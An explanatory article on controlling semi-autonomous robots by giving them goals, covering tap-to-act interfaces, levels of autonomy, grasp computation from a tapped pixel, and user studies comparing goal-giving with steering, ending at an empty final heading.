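# Controlling semi-autonomous robots by giving them goals: tap-to-act interfaces and how much to delegate

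## What does it mean to give a robot a goal instead of steering it?

A semi-autonomous robot does part of a job by itself and leaves the rest to a human operator. The operator is often far away and can see the robot's surroundings only through its cameras. People use such robots to inspect refineries, handle radioactive material, dispose of bombs and explore other planets. The operator can steer the robot from moment to moment, or give it a goal and let it work out how to move. Many systems combine the two, so their designers must decide which parts of a job to leave to the operator.

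Suppose a four-legged robot with an arm on its back is standing in front of a panel of pipes in a chemical plant, and somebody has to close a wheel-shaped valve on one of them. *SPIRIT* (2026), a paper on robot arms for the oil and gas industry, gives a reason to keep people away: industrial valves can fail and release hazardous substances, and a valve malfunction at the oil company Husky Energy led to an explosion in 2018.

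An operator in a control room can steer a robot's gripper to a valve with a joystick, moving it a little at a time, tilting the wrist and checking the video until the fingers close on the rim of the valve's wheel and the turning can start. The operator can instead give the robot a goal by tapping the valve in the camera picture. The robot then locates the valve in three dimensions, picks a grasp frame (the planned position and orientation of its gripper), plans a path for the arm past the neighbouring pipes, and turns the wheel.

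*UGV-CBRN* (2024) describes a ground robot for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear disasters. Its operator positions the arm on a valve manually because valve designs and site conditions vary so much. To take a powder sample, the operator triggers preset arm movements one at a time and corrects the arm's position between them. *From Perception to Assistance* (da Silva, Godoy and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that is closer to tap-to-act control and runs on Spot, a commercial four-legged robot. The operator enters the words "wheel valve", and a vision-language model (an AI model that can locate an object in an image from a text description) finds the valve in the gripper camera's picture.

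"Tap-to-act" is only a descriptive label for control in which the operator selects a target on a screen, by tapping, clicking or similar, and the robot plans and performs the action on it. Researchers mostly call the interface "point-and-click control" and the division of labour "supervisory control" or "supervised autonomy". They also use "shared autonomy", which can cover almost any mixture of human and robot control.

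### Who does what at the valve

Four terms mark out the range between a robot that only obeys and one that needs nobody.

- **Teleoperation (steering).** A person controls the robot's motion continuously from a distance. At the valve, the operator does the aiming, the collision avoidance and the turning, and the motors follow.
- **Shared control.** Person and robot both shape the motion at the same time. The operator still drives the gripper, but the robot bends its path towards the rim or away from a pipe. In da Silva and colleagues' system this pull sets in within 40 cm of the grasp frame, and the operator's own command remains the dominant term.
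- **Supervisory control.** A person gives commands that the robot carries out by itself, watches the result and steps in when needed. The operator taps the valve and the robot does the reaching, gripping and turning. Tap-to-act belongs here.
- **Full autonomy.** The robot also picks the goal. On its rounds it reads a pressure gauge, concludes that the valve should be shut, and shuts it.

Shared control has a simple mathematical form. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes a continuous blend of the human's command and the robot's into a single one, with a coefficient α between 0 and 1 that fixes how much each contributes. As a weighted sum:

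u_final = (1 − α) · u_human + α · u_robot

The operator has full control at α = 0, and the robot has full control at α = 1. Suppose α is 0.3, the operator pushes the gripper ahead at 10 cm per second, and the robot's own command is 10 cm per second to the left. The gripper then moves ahead at 7 cm per second and left at 3 cm per second. Supervisory control doesn't fit this picture very well, because after the tap the operator sends no motion command for the robot to blend with its own. In effect, α jumps to 1 and stays there until the job ends or the operator intervenes. Engineers sometimes call this trading control, as opposed to sharing it.

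People use the terms teleoperation, telemanipulation and telerobotics almost interchangeably, as Niemeyer (2016) notes in the handbook chapter *Telerobotics*. Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* counts any extension of a person's sensing and manipulation to a remote place as teleoperation, which would include tapping a target as well as steering with a joystick. The narrow sense, steering only, is more useful for comparing the two. *Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey about remotely operated ground robots, describes a continuum that runs from direct, safeguarded and shared-control teleoperation to supervised autonomy. In safeguarded teleoperation, the operator drives and the robot steps in only to prevent something like a collision. Da Silva and colleagues' system has an "autonomous mode", which the operator triggers by holding up two fingers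 to a camera. In the terms above, this is supervisory control, because a person has named the target and given the go-ahead.

Using a mouse or touchscreen does not by itself make something supervisory control. *Strategies for Human-in-the-Loop Robotic Grasping* (Leeper, Hsiao and colleagues, 2012) describes four ways of picking up household objects using the same point-and-click screen. In the first, the operator drags rings and arrows on the screen and the real gripper follows in real time, which is direct control with a mouse instead of a joystick. In the second, the operator places a virtual gripper and approves it before the real one moves there in a straight line. Leeper and colleagues class this as shared control, though the person and robot take turns more than they act together. The last two are supervisory control, because the operator chooses only the final grasp, with or without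 suggestions from the robot, and leaves the collision-free path to the robot.

### Where supervisory control came from

People first steered robot arms from a distance to avoid danger. In the 1940s Raymond Goertz, at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, developed pairs of linked arms for handling radioactive material. The operator moved one arm outside a sealed "hot cell" and the other copied the movement inside. Electric and hydraulic drives soon replaced the mechanical tapes and cables, as Sheridan recounts, and with closed-circuit television the operator could be any distance away. The US Navy fitted such arms to submarines, and offshore oil firms used them in place of divers.

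All of this was steering, and it worked because the link was tight. The operator's hand felt the resistance that the far arm met, with hardly any lag. Space flight broke that condition. William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan, two engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out the problem and their answer to it in IEEE Spectrum (1967). When the picture comes back late, operators fall into a move-and-wait habit: they make a short move blind, stop, wait one full loop of the signal to see what happened, and then make the next. This is accurate, but the time adds up in a straight line:

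total time ≈ time spent moving + (number of moves × loop delay)

Ferrell and Sheridan put the average loop delay to the Moon at 2.6 seconds. If closing our valve took 20 separate moves, doing it on the Moon would mean 52 seconds of added waiting, which is tolerable. They gave a minimum of 188 seconds for Mars, but that is about the one-way signal time at closest approach. The full loop is roughly twice as long, so the same 20 moves would mean more than two hours of waiting.

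Engineers can't shorten the delay, but they can reduce the number of moves that need an answer from Earth. Ferrell and Sheridan proposed putting a computer next to the remote arm and splitting control into two levels. The remote computer runs the arm, processes its sensor data and makes routine decisions. The person occasionally sets a sequence of subgoals, adjusts settings, makes decisions the computer can't, and if necessary guides the arm directly. They also added a third loop, entirely on the operator's side, in which a local computer models the remote machine so that the operator can see a predicted result without waiting for the real one.

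A fully autonomous robot and one under supervisory control both need some intelligence on the robot's end, but supervisory control is designed for a robot that will need human help.

Their article also describes a precursor of the tap. They distinguished symbolic commands, which the operator types or selects, from "analogic" ones, in which the operator's movement resembles the intended movement or place. They suggested combining the two in commands such as "GET (that object)", where the brackets stand for pointing with the control arm. Tapping a picture of a valve likewise points to the object, and the verb comes from a menu or from the robot's guess at what people normally do with a valve.

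Giving a robot a goal has advantages besides coping with delay. The robot can react faster than a distant person when its arm is about to hit something or drop what it holds, which Sheridan notes is an advantage even on links with no delay. Steering also requires someone to choose how the joints move. Placing a gripper takes six numbers, three for position and three for orientation, and an arm with six joints has just enough freedom to match them. If the arm is mounted on a body that also moves, there are infinitely many ways to bring the gripper to the same spot. People choose among such options without thinking when they move their own limbs, but not when they use a joystick and a flat picture. According to Da Silva and colleagues, a person steering such an arm must command it, manage the viewpoint, avoid obstacles, and handle contact with objects under limited feedback, all at once.

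Full autonomy often depends on reliable perception, exact calibration and objects the robot already knows, none of which is easy to guarantee in a cluttered plant. Supervisory control relies on the operator for what is hardest to program in advance, such as knowing which of six similar valves is the right one.

### Ten levels and four stages

When a person and a computer share control, it helps to be able to state how much each has. The best-known scale for this comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on underwater vehicles and their arms. It runs from a computer that gives no help to one that ignores the person. The examples in the right-hand column apply the scale to the valve.

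| Level | What the computer does | At the valve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts | The operator steers all the way |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options | The screen shows every possible grasp |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows three good grasps |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen shows the best grasp; the operator steers to it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The arm moves after the operator presses "go" |
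| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The arm moves in five seconds unless the operator cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The robot closes the valve and reports it |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The operator has to query the valve's state |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The robot reports only what its program counts as worth reporting |
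| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | The robot runs the valves alone |

Critics have long complained that a single ladder of autonomy levels hides differences within a job, because a robot can be very independent in one part and dependent on a person in another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore divided a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting), each of which can have its own level. They meant the model to guide choices about which functions to automate and how far, reasoning that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

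In tap-to-act, the operator and robot divide the work differently at each stage. Both help acquire information: the robot's cameras and depth sensors collect the data, while the operator looks at the picture and may ask for another angle. In analysis, the robot computes the valve's outline and position, and the operator recognises it as the valve specified in the work order. The robot does almost all of the work in the action stage.

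The decision stage has two parts: the person decides what to do, and the robot decides how to do it, including which grasp and path to use and how fast to move. So a tap has no single level on the ten-level scale. The choice of target is at level 1, or at 2 or 3 if the robot highlights things the operator could tap. The choice of grasp and path is at level 5 if the robot waits for the operator's approval before moving (a confirmation step), at 6 if a countdown runs, and at 7 if the arm moves at once and reports afterwards. Two interfaces that look identical until the tap can therefore differ by two levels because only one has a "go" button.

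The line between what the robot should do and how it should do it isn't always clear. Tapping a valve doesn't specify which way to turn it or how far. If the stem is corroded, the gripper's force may matter more than anything the operator chose, even though it looks like a detail of execution.

### Terms for the operator's side

After the tap, the operator mostly watches and judges. Researchers use a few terms from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, to describe how well operators do this.

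Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on. The formal definition, which IEEE's *Situational Awareness* traces to a 1995 paper by the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving the relevant things in a given space and time, understanding what they mean, and predicting what they will do next. An operator might see that only one finger of the gripper touches the rim, understand that the grip is poor, and expect it to slip when the wheel starts to turn. Researchers often measure situation awareness by freezing a simulated task without warning, blanking the screen and asking the operator about the scene. A related worry is the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who have been watching automation are slower or worse at noticing a fault and taking over.

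Trust is an attitude, roughly the operator's expectation that the robot will do what they need when that is not certain, and researchers measure it with questionnaires. Reliance is what the operator does, such as approving a grasp without inspecting it or looking away while the arm moves, and researchers measure it by recording behaviour. An operator who trusts a robot very little may still rely on it, for example by leaving it unchecked because they have nine other jobs to do.

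Over-trust, despite its name, also refers to reliance. It means relying on a robot more than its reliability in that situation warrants. Measuring it requires records of what the operator did and how often the robot was right. A typical test counts how many wrong proposals people accept.

Workload is the mental and physical effort a task demands. Researchers usually measure it with NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance.

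## How does a tap on a screen become a finished action?

A tap gives the robot two numbers, the column and row of a pixel. A grasp frame, which sets the gripper's position and orientation, takes six numbers, and the arm also needs a route that avoids the neighbouring pipes. Software works out the grasp frame and route from the tap in a series of steps, and an early error usually carries through to the end.

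### From a pixel to a point in space

A pixel fixes only a direction. Every point on a straight line out from the lens lands on the same pixel, so the robot also needs to know how far along that line the object is. It gets this from a depth camera, which measures a distance for each pixel. The sideways position then follows from standard camera geometry:

X = (u − c_x) · d / f_x

Here u is the column of the tapped pixel, c_x is the column at the camera's optical centre (usually near the middle of the picture), d is the depth, and f_x is the focal length in pixels. X is the point's distance to the right of the camera's axis. The same formula with rows instead of columns gives the height, and d is the third coordinate.

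Suppose f_x is 600 pixels, c_x is 320, and the rim of the valve is 2 m away. A tap on column 440 puts the rim at (440 − 320) × 2 / 600 = 0.40 m to the right. Each pixel spans 2/600 m at that distance, about 3.3 mm, so a tap 15 pixels off causes a 5 cm error, enough for the gripper to miss the rim. At half a metre the same slip causes an error of only 1.25 cm, so it helps to bring the camera closer before choosing a grasp.

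A much smaller slip can cause a larger error if it crosses the edge of the object. If there is a wall behind the valve, 3 m from the camera, the finger might land on column 445, five pixels too far right and just past the rim. At the rim's depth, five pixels would be an error of 1.7 cm. But the depth camera now measures 3 m, and the formula gives (445 − 320) × 3 / 600 = 0.625 m, which puts the target a metre further away and 22 cm to the right. With wheel-shaped valves, this can also happen inside the rim, because the wall is visible between the spokes.

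One partial remedy is to take the median depth of a small patch of pixels. Da Silva and colleagues do this with a 5 × 5 patch when they track the operator's wrist with a depth camera. If 13 of the 25 pixels fall on a rim at 2 m and 12 on a wall at 3 m, the average is 2.48 m, a point in empty air, while the median is 2 m. But if one of the rim pixels fell on the wall instead, the median would jump to 3 m.

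Sometimes the robot gets no depth reading. According to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Arm Safety and Operations Manual* (2025), the depth sensor in Spot's gripper can't detect glass or clear plastic and may miss black surfaces, which absorb its infrared light. The company advises covering a dark door handle with coloured tape.

The point is also correct only relative to where the camera was when it took the picture. To use the point, the robot has to know that position and how far it has moved since. *Simulation Setup Tutorial 4* explains that operators of the PR2, a two-armed research robot, need a fresh 3D snapshot after driving because the robot's estimate of its own movement is too rough for the old points to line up. Errors of this kind add up. In *AR Point&Click* (Gu, Croft and Cosgun, 2022), people pointed at places on the floor through an augmented-reality headset, while the headset and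 the robot each tracked its own position. The robot stopped an average of 13.7 cm from the intended spot, which is accurate enough for parking a robot but far too coarse for gripping a valve.

### From a point to a grasp

The robot next needs the object's outline so that it can centre its grip and tell the object from the obstacles around it. The outline also lets the user tap less precisely, since any tap inside it selects the same object.

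Many early systems outlined objects by finding a flat surface, such as a tabletop, and treating each separate lump above it as an object. This fails when objects are stacked or crowded, or when there is no flat surface. Klein, Illing and colleagues (2017), in *Hierarchical Salient Object Detection for Assisted Grasping*, used colour pictures instead, on a robot built for bomb disposal. Their software splits the picture into tiny patches and keeps merging the two most similar neighbours until the whole picture is one region. Each pixel therefore belongs to a nested series of regions, which might be a label, a bottle, a shelf and a cabinet. A click selects the region that stands out most from its surroundings. If that is the label, the operator can step up to the bottle.

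The operator then clicks a rough grasp point, and the software works out the rest of the grasp frame. It calculates which direction the surface faces at that point and aligns the gripper with that direction. If the surface faces upwards, the gripper comes down from above and turns so that its jaws close across the narrowest width. Otherwise, the gripper comes in from the side with its jaws level. The software also moves the grasp point to the middle of the object, so a click near the left edge of a bottle still gives a centred grip.

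This works less well when the camera has seen only one side of the object. PickNik, a robotics software company, warns in its documentation that partial 3D data can lead to strange grasps and recommends adding views from other angles.

The planned path must keep the arm away from everything except the object it is supposed to touch. Path planners commonly block all contact, including the grasp itself, until someone makes an exception for the gripper and its target, according to Viam's *Pick an object*. Leeper and colleagues split the movement into two stages. The arm first moves to a point 10 cm short of the grasp, avoiding all collisions on the way. Over the last 10 cm, the software checks only the arm for collisions and lets the gripper push other objects aside, because otherwise it could not take anything out of a cluttered pile.

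Spot's standard software does less than this. Its obstacle avoidance covers the body and legs, but Boston Dynamics cautions that it won't stop the arm from hitting things. An operator who has just watched the robot steer itself around a crate could easily expect the arm to avoid obstacles too.

Klein and colleagues tested their chain on 30 grasps of ten household and workshop objects, most of them inside a cabinet, and 27 worked the first time. Of the other three, one worked on the second try, and one needed the operator to turn a joint by a few degrees because the planner had got stuck with an object too close to the back of the cabinet. The third failed because the gripper had brushed a cardboard box and knocked it over while fetching a different object, leaving the box with its largest side facing out, too wide for the jaws. No check on the earlier grasp would have caught this, because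 that grasp had succeeded.

### Confirming, checking and stopping

A confirmation step lets the software test whether a grasp is physically possible, and the operator check whether it is the intended one, before the arm moves. In Leeper and colleagues' interface, a virtual gripper turns green if the robot can reach the grasp without a collision and red if it can't. The operator can't confirm a grasp while the gripper is red.

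Spot's tablet offers two ways to grasp an object. With "Pick Up Object", meant for small movable things, the operator touches the object in the camera picture, sets how deep in the gripper it should sit, and picks an orientation. The robot then approaches and tries the grasp without further confirmation. With the "Grasp Wizard", the operator drags the approach angle, target and gripper orientation into place and brings the gripper in with a slider. If an "Auto Grasp" button appears, the robot can finish the grasp. Boston Dynamics recommends the wizard when "Pick Up Object" keeps failing, but it requires the operator to do some of the steering.

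According to *Arm Control*, a software guide for the Spot robot, Spot picks up an object by walking to it, unfolding its arm, looking at the object through the gripper camera, walking closer and then grasping it. The gripper camera's view matters because at close range an error of a few pixels amounts to only millimetres.

The operator also has to judge, by eye or through the cameras, whether the grasp worked, and press either "Continue, grasp succeeded" or "Reset, grasp failed". Boston Dynamics warns that continuing with a bad grip can make the robot and arm move suddenly. Some grippers can detect whether they are holding something, but this doesn't show whether it is the right object or whether the grip is good. If a soft object sticks to the jaws after release, Spot's software wrongly records the gripper as empty, and the operator has to correct this in a menu.

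Once Spot has gripped the valve, the operator closes it by choosing "Turn Wheel" from a list of preset motions on the tablet, setting the direction and maximum force, and tilting a joystick to apply the force. The robot coordinates its joints and keeps its balance. So the operator controls Spot by giving it goals only until it grips the valve, and turning the valve is closer to steering with a force limit.

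Stopping the robot can also be dangerous. One press of the stop button makes Spot stand still and hold its arm in place. A second press cuts power to the motors, so the arm collapses and the body sinks to the ground. On stairs or a slope, the robot may tip over. Boston Dynamics tells operators to assume that the arm could swing up to 1.2 m to the front or rear and 2 m to the side when the power is cut. If the robot loses contact with its operator, it normally sits down and powers off. According to Boston Dynamics' *AutoReturn Service*, the operator can instead set it to walk back the way it came, although moving without supervision may make things worse in some places.

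### From laser pointers to tablets

The idea of clicking on the physical world predates touchscreens on robots. In 2008 Charles Kemp and colleagues built a robot that fetched whatever a person marked with a laser pointer, and they described the result as a "clickable world". The laser spot identified the target, as a tapped pixel does on a screen. According to Gu and colleagues, later work extended the method to driving, but only to preset destinations.

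A laser pointer works only if the person is in the room, whereas a screen can be used from elsewhere. In 2012, Leeper and colleagues had operators control a PR2 robot from a separate computer, which showed a live picture beside a 3D model of the scene. *Adjustable Autonomy for Mobile Teleoperation of Personal Service Robots*, published the same year by Muszynski, Stückler and Behnke, describes a similar set of functions on an 8.9-inch tablet. The user could tap a place on the floor to send the robot there, tap anywhere in the picture to make it look, or tap one of the boxes drawn around detected objects to have it grasp that object. The robot could drive to a tapped place only if the depth camera had a reading there. If something went wrong, the user could switch to virtual joysticks on the same screen, or move up a level and combine several skills into a task.

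After tapping an object, the operator still has to choose what the robot should do with it. *A Knowledge-Driven Shared Autonomy Human-Robot-Interface for Tablet Computers*, from Germany's aerospace centre (DLR), describes a robot that works out in advance which actions are possible and offers the operator only those.

Boston Dynamics brought these functions to a commercial product, Spot. It released the robot's arm in February 2021 with a "Touch to Grasp" function, according to The Robot Report. To make Spot walk, the operator can use joysticks or "touch-to-go", tapping a spot in the picture and letting the robot find its way there. MFE's *Boston Dynamics Spot Scout*, a reseller's page, calls touch-to-go the preferred method for precise navigation when the connection is slow. Ferrell and Sheridan applied the same reasoning to the Moon. Programmers can build their own versions with the functions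 in Boston Dynamics' *Arm Services*, which accept a pixel as the target, along with restrictions such as "only grasp from above" and a limit on how far the robot may shift the grasp from the marked point. To open a door, the person marks the handle and the hinge.

### The São Paulo system

Da Silva and colleagues at the University of São Paulo presented a system in July 2026 in which the operator types the target instead of tapping it, and steers by moving an arm in front of a depth camera. Most of the chain is the same, but it runs continuously while the operator and robot move.

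The software waits until the gripper camera is almost still, rotates the picture upright, and passes it with the prompt to the vision-language model, Qwen3-VL. The model returns a box around the object, a confidence score and a few candidate grasp points. SAM 2, a model that outlines and tracks objects in video, then draws an outline from each candidate point, and the software keeps the point whose outline best matches the box. Qwen3-VL typically takes 2.2 seconds, and the camera may have moved by then, so the software converts the chosen point to a position in space and projects it back into the current picture before tracking begins.

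SAM 2 then follows the object through three cameras, updating its outline two to two and a half times a second. The grasp frame moves only if several measurements in a row show that the object has moved. If the arm blocks the view, the frame freezes at its last position. Meanwhile, the software maps obstacles within 1.5 m of the cameras as 5 cm cubes and updates the map twice a second. It removes the valve from this map because the controller would otherwise keep the gripper away from the valve.

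The controller runs 50 times a second. Each time, it simulates 400 possible movements over the next half second or so and scores them on how closely they follow the command, how smooth they are, and whether they strain a joint or hit something. The arm then follows an average weighted towards the best-scoring movements. In one test the operator deliberately aimed 6 cm inside a traffic cone, and the robot's hand stayed at least 18 cm from it. The cone was stationary, though, and with a map that refreshes every half second, something moving at 0.5 m per second could travel 25 cm between updates.

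The operator must make the two-finger gesture and then a fist to hand over the grasp, so a single stray gesture doesn't start the arm moving. The same controller moves the gripper to the grasp frame, and Spot's built-in grasp function handles the last few centimetres.

Da Silva and colleagues then removed parts of the system to find out what each contributed. One task was to grip a valve on a cluttered panel and give it a quarter turn, and the other was to pick up a power drill and put it down elsewhere. Any contact with the surrounding structure counted as a failure.

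| Condition | Valve | Drill |
|---|---|---|
| Plain teleoperation | 0/5 | 1/5 |
| With collision avoidance only | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| With the pull towards the target only | 3/5 | 4/5 |
| With both (full assistance) | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Autonomous approach and grasp | 4/5 | 4/5 |

The two kinds of help fixed different problems. Collision avoidance alone kept the arm from touching the structure, but the operator often couldn't line up the final grip. With the pull alone, most grips succeeded, but fast movements and fine corrections sometimes made the arm hit something.

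The two autonomous failures, one in each task, came from bad depth estimates in Spot's grasp function, which put the final grasp in the wrong place. Both times the operator took over and finished the job with shared control. Depth is also the problem when a tap slips off the edge of a valve. The vision-language model, the newest component, found the right object in every trial.

These trials provide limited evidence. Only two people operated the robot, and the second did so only to confirm that the framework worked for someone else. Full assistance succeeded in all ten trials and autonomous execution in eight, but if the two were equally reliable, two failures among 20 trials would both fall in the same group about 47% of the time. The operator also performed the quarter turn in every condition, so even the autonomous condition needed human help. Plain teleoperation succeeded in only one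 trial of ten, and its gap from full assistance is too large to be luck. But that gap only shows how much assistance helps someone steering with arm movements, which is a hard way to steer. The robot's hand strayed from the operator's movements by about 6 cm, and the study had no joystick for comparison. The larger user studies in the next section are needed to judge whether giving goals works better than steering in general.

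### Stated and inferred goals

The operator states the goal with a tap or a typed prompt. Some shared-control systems instead infer the goal, for example from the direction the operator pushes the joystick, and begin to help before the operator has named one. This saves a step and lets the operator keep both hands on the controls. But the robot may guess wrong, and the arm will already be moving when it does.

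The blending rule, u_final = (1 − α) · u_human + α · u_robot, shows how much a wrong guess affects the final command. The rule works for positions as well as speeds. Da Silva and colleagues' pull has this form, with positions as the commands and α set to 0.2 near the target.

If the operator aims exactly at the left of two valves 30 cm apart, but the robot has inferred the right one, then at α = 0.2 the gripper ends up 0.2 × 30 = 6 cm to the right of the correct valve. To cancel this error, the operator has to aim 7.5 cm to the left of the correct valve. At α = 0.5, the gripper is 15 cm off, halfway between the valves, and the operator has to aim 30 cm to the left. At α = 0.8, it is 24 cm off and the correction is 1.2 m. For valves a distance D apart, the error is αD and the correction is αD / (1 − α), which grows without limit as α approaches 1. A strong pull towards the wrong valve can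 therefore be impossible for the operator to correct.

A wrong guess can get worse if the robot updates it from the gripper's actual movement. The pull moves the gripper towards the wrong valve, and that movement looks like further evidence that the operator wanted that valve. Da Silva and colleagues avoid part of this problem by measuring distance from where the operator is aiming. Their system also has a stated target, so its pull can be badly timed or badly placed but can't switch to another valve on its own.

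With tap-to-act, the operator isn't steering continuously and so can't steer against a wrong movement. A mistaken target sends the gripper all the way to the wrong valve unless somebody stops it. But the interface outlines the wrong object before anything moves, and a confirmation step gives the operator a chance to notice. When the robot infers the goal, the first sign of a mistake may be the arm pulling to one side.

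### What language models add

Typing "wheel valve" doesn't fully specify a goal. If the panel has six wheel valves, the operator must again rely on the model to infer which one is meant. A tap identifies the valve, while words are better for saying what to do with it. Combining them would give a modern form of Ferrell and Sheridan's "GET (that object)".

Words have an advantage when there's no obvious object to tap, as with an empty space on a shelf. Ordinary vision-language models are poor at turning such descriptions into exact positions. RoboPoint was trained to do this better, using artificially generated 3D scenes in which software can calculate how things are arranged. It outputs a set of points in the picture where the robot should act. Jetson AI Lab has published a tutorial for connecting it to Spot, so that the robot follows a typed instruction to pick something up and put it down.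 Like a tap, each point still needs a depth reading and a path.

Speed also limits where these models can be used. In the São Paulo system, the language model takes 2.2 seconds, during which the controller runs about 110 cycles. Da Silva and colleagues therefore call the model only when the operator asks for a new target or wants to find the object again, and leave the moment-to-moment work to faster software.

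Vision-language-action models replace most of this chain by turning camera images and an instruction directly into robot motion. RT-2, an early example from Google in 2023, generates movements much as a language model generates words. These models could help most with handling an object after gripping it, where tapping is weakest. For example, Da Silva and colleagues' grasp frame is based on a single point and doesn't include the axis on which a valve turns, but a model trained on examples of people turning valves might learn the whole movement.

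Such a model may not produce a grasp frame or a complete path before the robot starts to move. The operator then has nothing specific to approve, and pressing "go" only means that they trust the model in general. Designers can restore part of this check by having one model mark the target in the picture and letting another move the arm only after the operator confirms the target. This helps keep the robot from turning the wrong valve, but it doesn't prevent a bad grip on the right one.

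## Do operators do better by giving goals than by steering?

Novices pick up more objects and cause fewer serious collisions when they tell a robot what to grasp than when they steer its gripper themselves. The advantage shrinks when the operator is skilled, and it can reverse when the robot does its part of the task badly. It also depends on which steering method the experimenters used for comparison, because some are much worse than others.

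### Dragging the gripper or clicking on the object

Leeper and colleagues ran the most informative of these comparisons, using the four point-and-click strategies described earlier. They randomly assigned each of 48 adults, most of whom knew little about robots, to one strategy. Everyone spent ten minutes on each of three scenes: a pile of household objects on a table, the same pile with six fragile-looking vases added, and a small crowded shelf. An experimenter took each object away once the robot had lifted it, so the scores measure grasping, not carrying.

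| Strategy | What the operator does | Mean objects grasped in ten minutes | Most in one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Drags the real gripper all the way | 3.71 | 7 |
| Waypoints | Places a virtual gripper, approves the move, repeats | 3.11 | 8 |
| Own grasp | Places the final grasp and leaves the path to the robot | 6.19 | 11 |
| Suggested grasp | Picks or adjusts a grasp that the robot proposes | 6.13 | 12 |

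The jump in performance comes between waypoints and own grasp, where the robot takes over planning the path. Operators no longer had to think about the arm's joints or keep its elbow away from the vases, and they grasped about twice as many objects. Approving each move before it happened didn't help by itself. The waypoint group did slightly worse than the people who dragged the gripper directly, though the difference could be chance. They also found the work more boring than any other group did.

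People who had played 3D games grasped an average of 5.6 objects per round, compared with 3.9 for people who had played no games. This difference of 1.7 is smaller than the difference of about 2.5 between direct control and own grasp.

The two groups that let the robot plan the path also had fewer major collisions than the direct-control group, though the difference was clear only in the scene with the vases. Leeper and colleagues counted a collision as major if it moved or knocked over a vase or the shelf, or could have damaged the table or the robot. The path planner itself caused seven major collisions. Leeper and colleagues conclude that autonomy doesn't have to be perfect to be useful to an operator.

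A little arithmetic shows how imperfect it can be. Suppose the robot tries first, which takes a time T_robot, and succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the operator steers, which takes T_steer. The expected total is

T_robot + (1 − p) · T_steer

and this is less than T_steer whenever p is greater than T_robot / T_steer. If the robot needs 30 seconds and steering takes two minutes, letting the robot try first saves time on average as long as it succeeds more than a quarter of the time. The calculation assumes that the operator notices the failure at once and that it costs nothing but time. A broken vase doesn't fit it, and neither does a cracked pipe.

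Leeper and colleagues expected the extra help to lower workload too, but questionnaire scores did not differ significantly between the strategies. One possible reason is that everyone had the same amount of time, so people with more help may have used it to grasp more objects rather than to reduce their effort.

The other surprise is that suggested grasps did not improve performance. On the shelf, people who placed their own grasps did somewhat better than those who got suggestions, but the difference may be due to chance (the reported p-value is above 0.05). The operators' comments suggest several causes. The software checked whether the arm could reach a grasp without hitting anything, but not whether the object would stay in the gripper, and some people assumed that any grasp that passed this check was a good one. One said that "because I trusted the grasp planner so much I executed without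 fully verifying". Others trusted the software too little and changed a good suggestion into a bad one. The suggestions also took about three seconds to appear, which some operators found frustrating.

Suggestions look more useful in *A Comparison of Remote Robot Teleoperation Interfaces for General Object Manipulation* (Kent, Saldanha and Chernova, 2017), which compared a two-click interface with the rings and arrows that roboticists traditionally use. In the two-click interface, the user clicks on an object and chooses one of a few proposed grasps. According to Tech Briefs, college students finished a task about two minutes faster with the clicks and made about one mistake per task instead of nearly four.

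Both of Kent's interfaces have the user give the robot a goal, so comparing them doesn't quite test goals against steering. The ring-and-arrow user turns and slides a virtual gripper into place, then sends the robot to it. The interfaces differ in whether the user or the software works out the grasp frame, which may explain why the results look so different from Leeper's. In Leeper's own-grasp strategy, one click put the virtual gripper beside the object and lined it up with the surface, whereas Kent's ring-and-arrow users had to position and align it themselves. The first computed grasp probably saves users a lot of work, much more than adding a choice of several does.

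### Better steering instead of more autonomy

Dragging rings and arrows with a mouse is a slow way to move a gripper, so Leeper's direct-control group had a weak form of steering. An experiment published in August 2026 shows how much the steering interface matters. García Cárdenas, Kenan and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of a Touchscreen-Based Teleoperation Interface for Robotic Manipulators*, had 20 people in Bristol control a robot arm in Genoa over the internet, with a signal delay of less than a tenth of a second. The task imitated swabbing in a nuclear plant, where workers wipe a surface to check it for contamination. Participants had to follow a wavy path and cover a rectangle, in three ways:

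- **Joystick.** They steered with an Xbox controller.
- **Touchscreen.** They moved a finger over the live picture of the surface, and the arm followed the finger.
- **One click.** They started a stored movement and watched the robot perform it.

The touchscreen mode is steering, though it looks like tap-to-act, because the operator's finger continuously sets the arm's position. The robot automatically controls only the force pressing the tool against the surface.

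Switching the steering interface from a joystick to a touchscreen cut the median completion time from 5.38 minutes to 2.50, with no change in who chose the path. Joystick times varied widely. Nine of the 20 people finished within three minutes, while at least half took more than five. The touchscreen also made the work more accurate. Coverage of the wavy path rose from 84.1% to 90.7%, and the area wiped outside the rectangle fell from 17.3% to 4.2%.

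Average workload on the 100-point NASA-TLX scale was 52 with the joystick, 43 with the touchscreen and 31 with one click. The one-click mode replayed a task that was fully known in advance. Nothing had moved and the operator had no decisions to make, so the drop from 43 to 31 shouldn't be read as the benefit of autonomy. García Cárdenas and colleagues included the mode to find the lowest workload one could hope for, not as a practical option for a plant, and left it out of the time comparison. A real tap-to-act system would need the operator to choose targets and check grasps, so its workload would probably be above 31, though we can't tell from this experiment by how much.

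They also estimated trust from each person's performance and from bodily signals such as skin conductance and facial temperature, and the estimates hardly differed between interfaces. One-click control scored 0.04 higher than the touchscreen, with a margin of error that includes zero, and the joystick scored 0.06 higher. On these figures the joystick is marginally ahead, although García Cárdenas and colleagues write that supervision yielded the highest trust. Automating the whole movement lowered workload considerably but had almost no measurable effect on trust.

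### Pointing at the goal or letting the robot guess

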